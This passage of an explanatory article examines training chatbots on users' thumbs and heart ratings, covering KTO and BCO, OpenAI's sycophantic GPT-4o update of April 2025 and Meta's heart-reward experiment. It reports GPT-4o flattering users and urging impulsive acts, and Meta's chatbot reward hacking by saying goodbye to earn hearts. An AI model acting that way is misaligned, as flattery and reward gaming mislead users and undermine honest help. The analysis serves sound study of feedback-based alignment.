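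Ethayarajh and colleagues had expected thumbs to be a weaker signal that developers could offset by collecting more ratings, so they looked for reasons why KTO did this well on the same data. One is that KTO learns very little from answers far from the reference point. The size of the update from an answer is proportional to σ(1 − σ), the same *p*(1 − *p*) factor that governs learning from pass-or-fail rewards. If the model has become much less likely to give an answer that got a thumbs up, the rating may well be a mistake, and ignoring it helps. The researchers acknowledge that KTO may also ignore difficult examples that would improve the model.

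These tests gave thumbs ratings an important advantage because every label came from a comparison. A thumbs up meant that an answer was better than another answer to the same prompt, so each prompt in effect had its own threshold between its two answers. Real users may instead approve of every answer to an easy question and reject even the best possible answer to a hard one.

### Better reference points and fresher answers

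*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats thumbs ratings as an ordinary classification problem. Its method, BCO, trains the language model so that the model's implicit rewards predict which answers got a thumbs up. The paper proves that, for any pair of answers, BCO's penalty is always larger than DPO's. Reducing BCO's penalty therefore also lowers the maximum possible value of DPO's, even though BCO doesn't require paired answers.

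BCO sets its reference point halfway between the average reward of liked answers and that of disliked ones. If training has brought these averages to −2 and −10, the reference point is −6, with the liked answers above it and the disliked ones below. Both averages can be negative because training often makes both kinds of answer less likely. KTO's reference point can't go below 0, so KTO treats the liked answers as if their rewards were still too low. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) also credits BCO's reference point with reducing bias and making training more stable.

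The two methods also differ in how hard they push on an answer with a thumbs up, leaving aside the factor β:

| Position of the liked answer, β(*r* − *z*₀) | Push under KTO | Push under BCO |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (far below the reference point) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 (far above it) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Evidence conflicts on which is better. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave KTO a logarithmic penalty, which pushes the model in the same way as BCO's, its mathematics score fell by 11 points. Jung and colleagues found that BCO beat KTO and roughly matched DPO on two sets of paired data, while KTO generally did worse than DPO. BCO's different reference point may explain part of the conflict. Label quality may also explain part of it, since a method that gives a lot of weight to surprising ratings should do well when they are right and badly when they are misclicks.

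Jung and colleagues also used HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores. For BCO and KTO, they turned the top score into a thumbs up and every other score into a thumbs down. For DPO, they used only which of two answers scored higher, not by how much. BCO beat DPO on all four base models, while KTO beat it only on the two smaller ones. Both the thumbs and the comparisons discard information from the scores, so these results don't show how thumbs compare with full five-point ratings.

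Another problem arises when liked and disliked answers come from different kinds of prompt. In an earlier version of their work, Jung and colleagues used ratings of GPT-3.5's answers, in which chat prompts earned many top scores and factual questions earned few. A model trained on such thumbs can confuse a hard type of question with a bad answer. Comparisons avoid this because both answers have the same prompt, so its difficulty cancels out, just as a rater's leniency does. The researchers therefore gave a thumbs down more weight if its prompt resembled those that usually got a thumbs up. In a test, this weighting and the shifted reference point together raised a small model's win rate against GPT-3.5 from 12.2% to 16.2%.

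Which model wrote the rated answers may matter more than whether users rate them singly or in pairs. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) compared training on a fixed set of answers with training on new answers that the model wrote as it improved. Training on new answers gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high with DPO, KTO and GRPO. A modified version of each method closed the gap by regularly updating the model used as a reference and limiting each token's influence on training, but only if the model being trained already assigned the fixed answers a fairly high probability. Thumbs data is also a fixed set, because users rated answers from whichever version of the chatbot was running at the time.

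The approach also works for diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text gradually instead of writing one word after another. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to one such model and reports win rates of 65.9% and 62.3% on two test sets.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also use thumbs as one reward among several in reinforcement learning. OpenAI did this in an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the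 previous version the next day.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On May 2, it gave a more specific account. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and had changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

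A useful reward can do harm once it has too much weight. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, but the flattering one is 10 percentage points more likely to get a thumbs up. The candid answer is ahead by 0.1 if the thumbs have a weight of 1, but the flattering answer is ahead by 0.1 if they have a weight of 3. OpenAI published neither the weights nor the number of thumbs it used, so outsiders can't work out how much of the change came from the thumbs.

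OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The update generally did well in standard evaluations, and in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

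One measure in these A/B tests was the share of thumbs up. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well on that measure. A larger test would have made the result more certain without revealing the problem. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

### A heart as a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed experiment with a similar signal. Meta trained a version of its chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, which users give by holding down on a message and choosing a heart. The company chose hearts partly because they seemed to go with lasting satisfaction. When hearts' share of a new user's feedback measure was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs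 up and 7% lower for thumbs down. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both react more and come back more.

Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages, adding enough with hearts to make up 10% of the total. They then used it to predict how often users would give hearts to new versions of the chatbot. Across ten versions that had not trained on hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the actual rate.

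They next trained three chatbots with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for hearts, and gave each version at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on hearts also scored worse on safety. They sounded more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

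The rise in goodbyes was reward hacking. People often gave a heart as they ended a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The chatbot with the highest weight learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times, it kept answering with farewells. The reward model had correctly learned which messages received hearts, but it couldn't distinguish hearts given for the goodbye from hearts given for the conversation before it.

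Han and colleagues changed the weight on user reactions while keeping the other two weights fixed, a test that OpenAI's accounts don't include. Tripling the weight roughly tripled the gain in hearts but quadrupled the loss of helpfulness, which supports OpenAI's explanation that the balance between rewards matters. The results don't show that thumbs would produce the same faults as hearts.

The experiment also shows that very rare reactions provide little information. At a rate of 0.1%, a reaction provides at most 0.011 bits per message about whether users liked it, compared with 1 bit for a thumb equally likely to be up or down. A million prompts produced only about 1,000 hearts for the original version and 1,097 for the moderate one. The 95% confidence interval for that 9.7% increase is 0.7% to 19%, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the calculation treats prompts from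 the same user as independent.

### Who rates and who stays silent

In Meta's training data, a response without a heart counted as a 0. Most of those zeros came from users who didn't react at all, many of whom were presumably satisfied. A thumbs down is a clearer sign of dissatisfaction, but a company that trains only on thumbs still learns nothing from users who press neither button.

If 1% of users rate an answer and 75% of those raters approve, the approval rate among all users could be anywhere from 0.75% to 99.75%. To narrow this range, the company has to assume something about the 99% who didn't rate. More ratings from the same kind of user don't help, so this loss is due to bias.

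Selective rating can also reward flattery even when it satisfies no more users. Suppose a candid answer and a flattering one each satisfy 60% of users, and 0.5% of dissatisfied users press thumbs down in both cases. If 1% of satisfied users press thumbs up after the candid answer, 75% of its ratings are positive. If flattery doubles that share to 2%, 86% of the flattering answer's ratings are positive. Training on these ratings would favour flattery because it makes satisfied users more likely to rate.

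Real users' praise can also be misleading. Han and colleagues found that their reward model penalized proper refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied what users wrote in two large collections of chatbot conversations and found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In one collection, many users who praised the chatbot were encouraging it to break its safety rules.

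### Would five stars have prevented it?

A five-point scale would have separated mild approval from enthusiasm, which could have helped if many people liked the flattery only a little. Suppose 90% of users would give a flattering answer four stars and the rest two, while 70% would give a candid answer five stars and the rest two. If four or more stars means a thumbs up, the flattering answer wins by 90% to 70%, but the candid answer has the higher average, at 4.1 stars to 3.8. If the 90% would give the flattering answer five stars instead, it wins on both measures. OpenAI's accounts don't include the ratings that would show which case is closer to what happened.

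The other possible causes have little to do with the number of levels. If flattered users are more willing to rate, they will be overrepresented among people who give star ratings too. A company could correct this by asking a random sample of users for ratings and following up with those who don't reply. A scale that takes more effort could make the sample less representative by putting off people with weak opinions.

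With five stars, people would still rate an answer soon after reading it. A user who is encouraged to quit her job may be delighted that evening and regret quitting a month later. Asking her again after a month would address this better than offering more levels on the day, even if the second question had only two answers. OpenAI said after the rollback that it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This is hard because many things besides one answer affect how someone feels later. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, can be much harder to predict from its responses.

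Users' liking for agreement would bias both thumbs and star ratings. If people sincerely prefer an answer that supports a false belief, a five-star scale only records that preference more precisely. Developers need a separate measure of whether the answer is true or wise, weighted heavily enough that users' approval can't override it.

No public experiment has trained the same chatbot on users' thumbs and on their five-point ratings and compared how sycophantic the two versions became. Ali and colleagues' comparison of rating scales comes closest, but it concerned toxicity and gave the five-point version more training pairs.

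A direct test would randomly assign users to rate answers with thumbs or stars, train a separate model on an equal number of each kind of rating, and measure how often each model agrees with a user's mistake. A third group could rate the same answers a week later to show whether the timing of a rating matters more than the number of levels on the scale. Without such an experiment, blaming the two-level scale for the GPT-4o episode is a guess, and the accounts from OpenAI and Meta better support the other explanations.

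### What users write after a bad answer

Many users who never press a button show their opinion in their next message, for example by writing "that's wrong" or rephrasing their request. Liu, Zhang and Choi read 109 conversations closely and found such feedback, most of it negative, in more than half of users' later messages. That makes it far more common than Meta's hearts.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini label feedback in a much larger set of conversations as positive or negative, then trained two models on these labels with KTO. On a test of difficult real requests, one model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on one collection of conversations and to 24.3 after training on the other. The second model's score barely changed with the first collection but rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with the second. Poor labels may explain some of these mixed results. In the conversations that the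 researchers had checked by hand, GPT-4o-mini missed nearly two-thirds of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about ratings that users give by pressing a thumb.

The researchers also tried using people's written feedback. They had a stronger model rewrite the rejected answers, either with the user's complaint or from the original prompt alone. A reward model gave higher scores to the rewrites made without the complaint. Training on the rewrites that used the complaint improved results on a test of short questions but worsened them on the harder test.

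Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such evaluations underrate feedback. They inserted errors into good answers to difficult prompts, so that they knew exactly what needed fixing. They then asked a large and a small model to improve the answers with different amounts of feedback. The table shows how often the models fixed the error:

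| Feedback | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The second row is close to a thumbs down. That one bit produced about a third of the improvement that a full correction did. The large model gained only 3.4 points from it, with a standard error of roughly 2, so the small model provides firmer evidence. A one-star rating would probably have added little to "the answer is wrong", because it doesn't show where the error is either. Unlike real users' thumbs, the simulated feedback was always right, and the models used it to correct an answer on the spot, not in training.

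When only the version written with a full correction had fixed the error, another language model acting as judge should always have chosen it, but for the large model's answers it did so in just 54.6% of cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that judges tended to miss the same errors that models couldn't fix without help, and that they overrated changes in style. With feedback from real conversations, the judge chose the corrected version only 34% of the time. That figure is less reliable because the automatic check of whether an answer had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with a human's verdict on real conversations.

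Real feedback also mixes complaints about errors with expressions of personal taste. The researchers' classifier labeled only 48% of the complaints as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A user who says a good pasta recipe should have been vegan is giving useful information about what she wants, but a chatbot that learned from her to make every recipe vegan would be worse for most people. Neither a thumbs down nor a low star rating would distinguish her complaint from that of a user whose recipe had left out the pasta.
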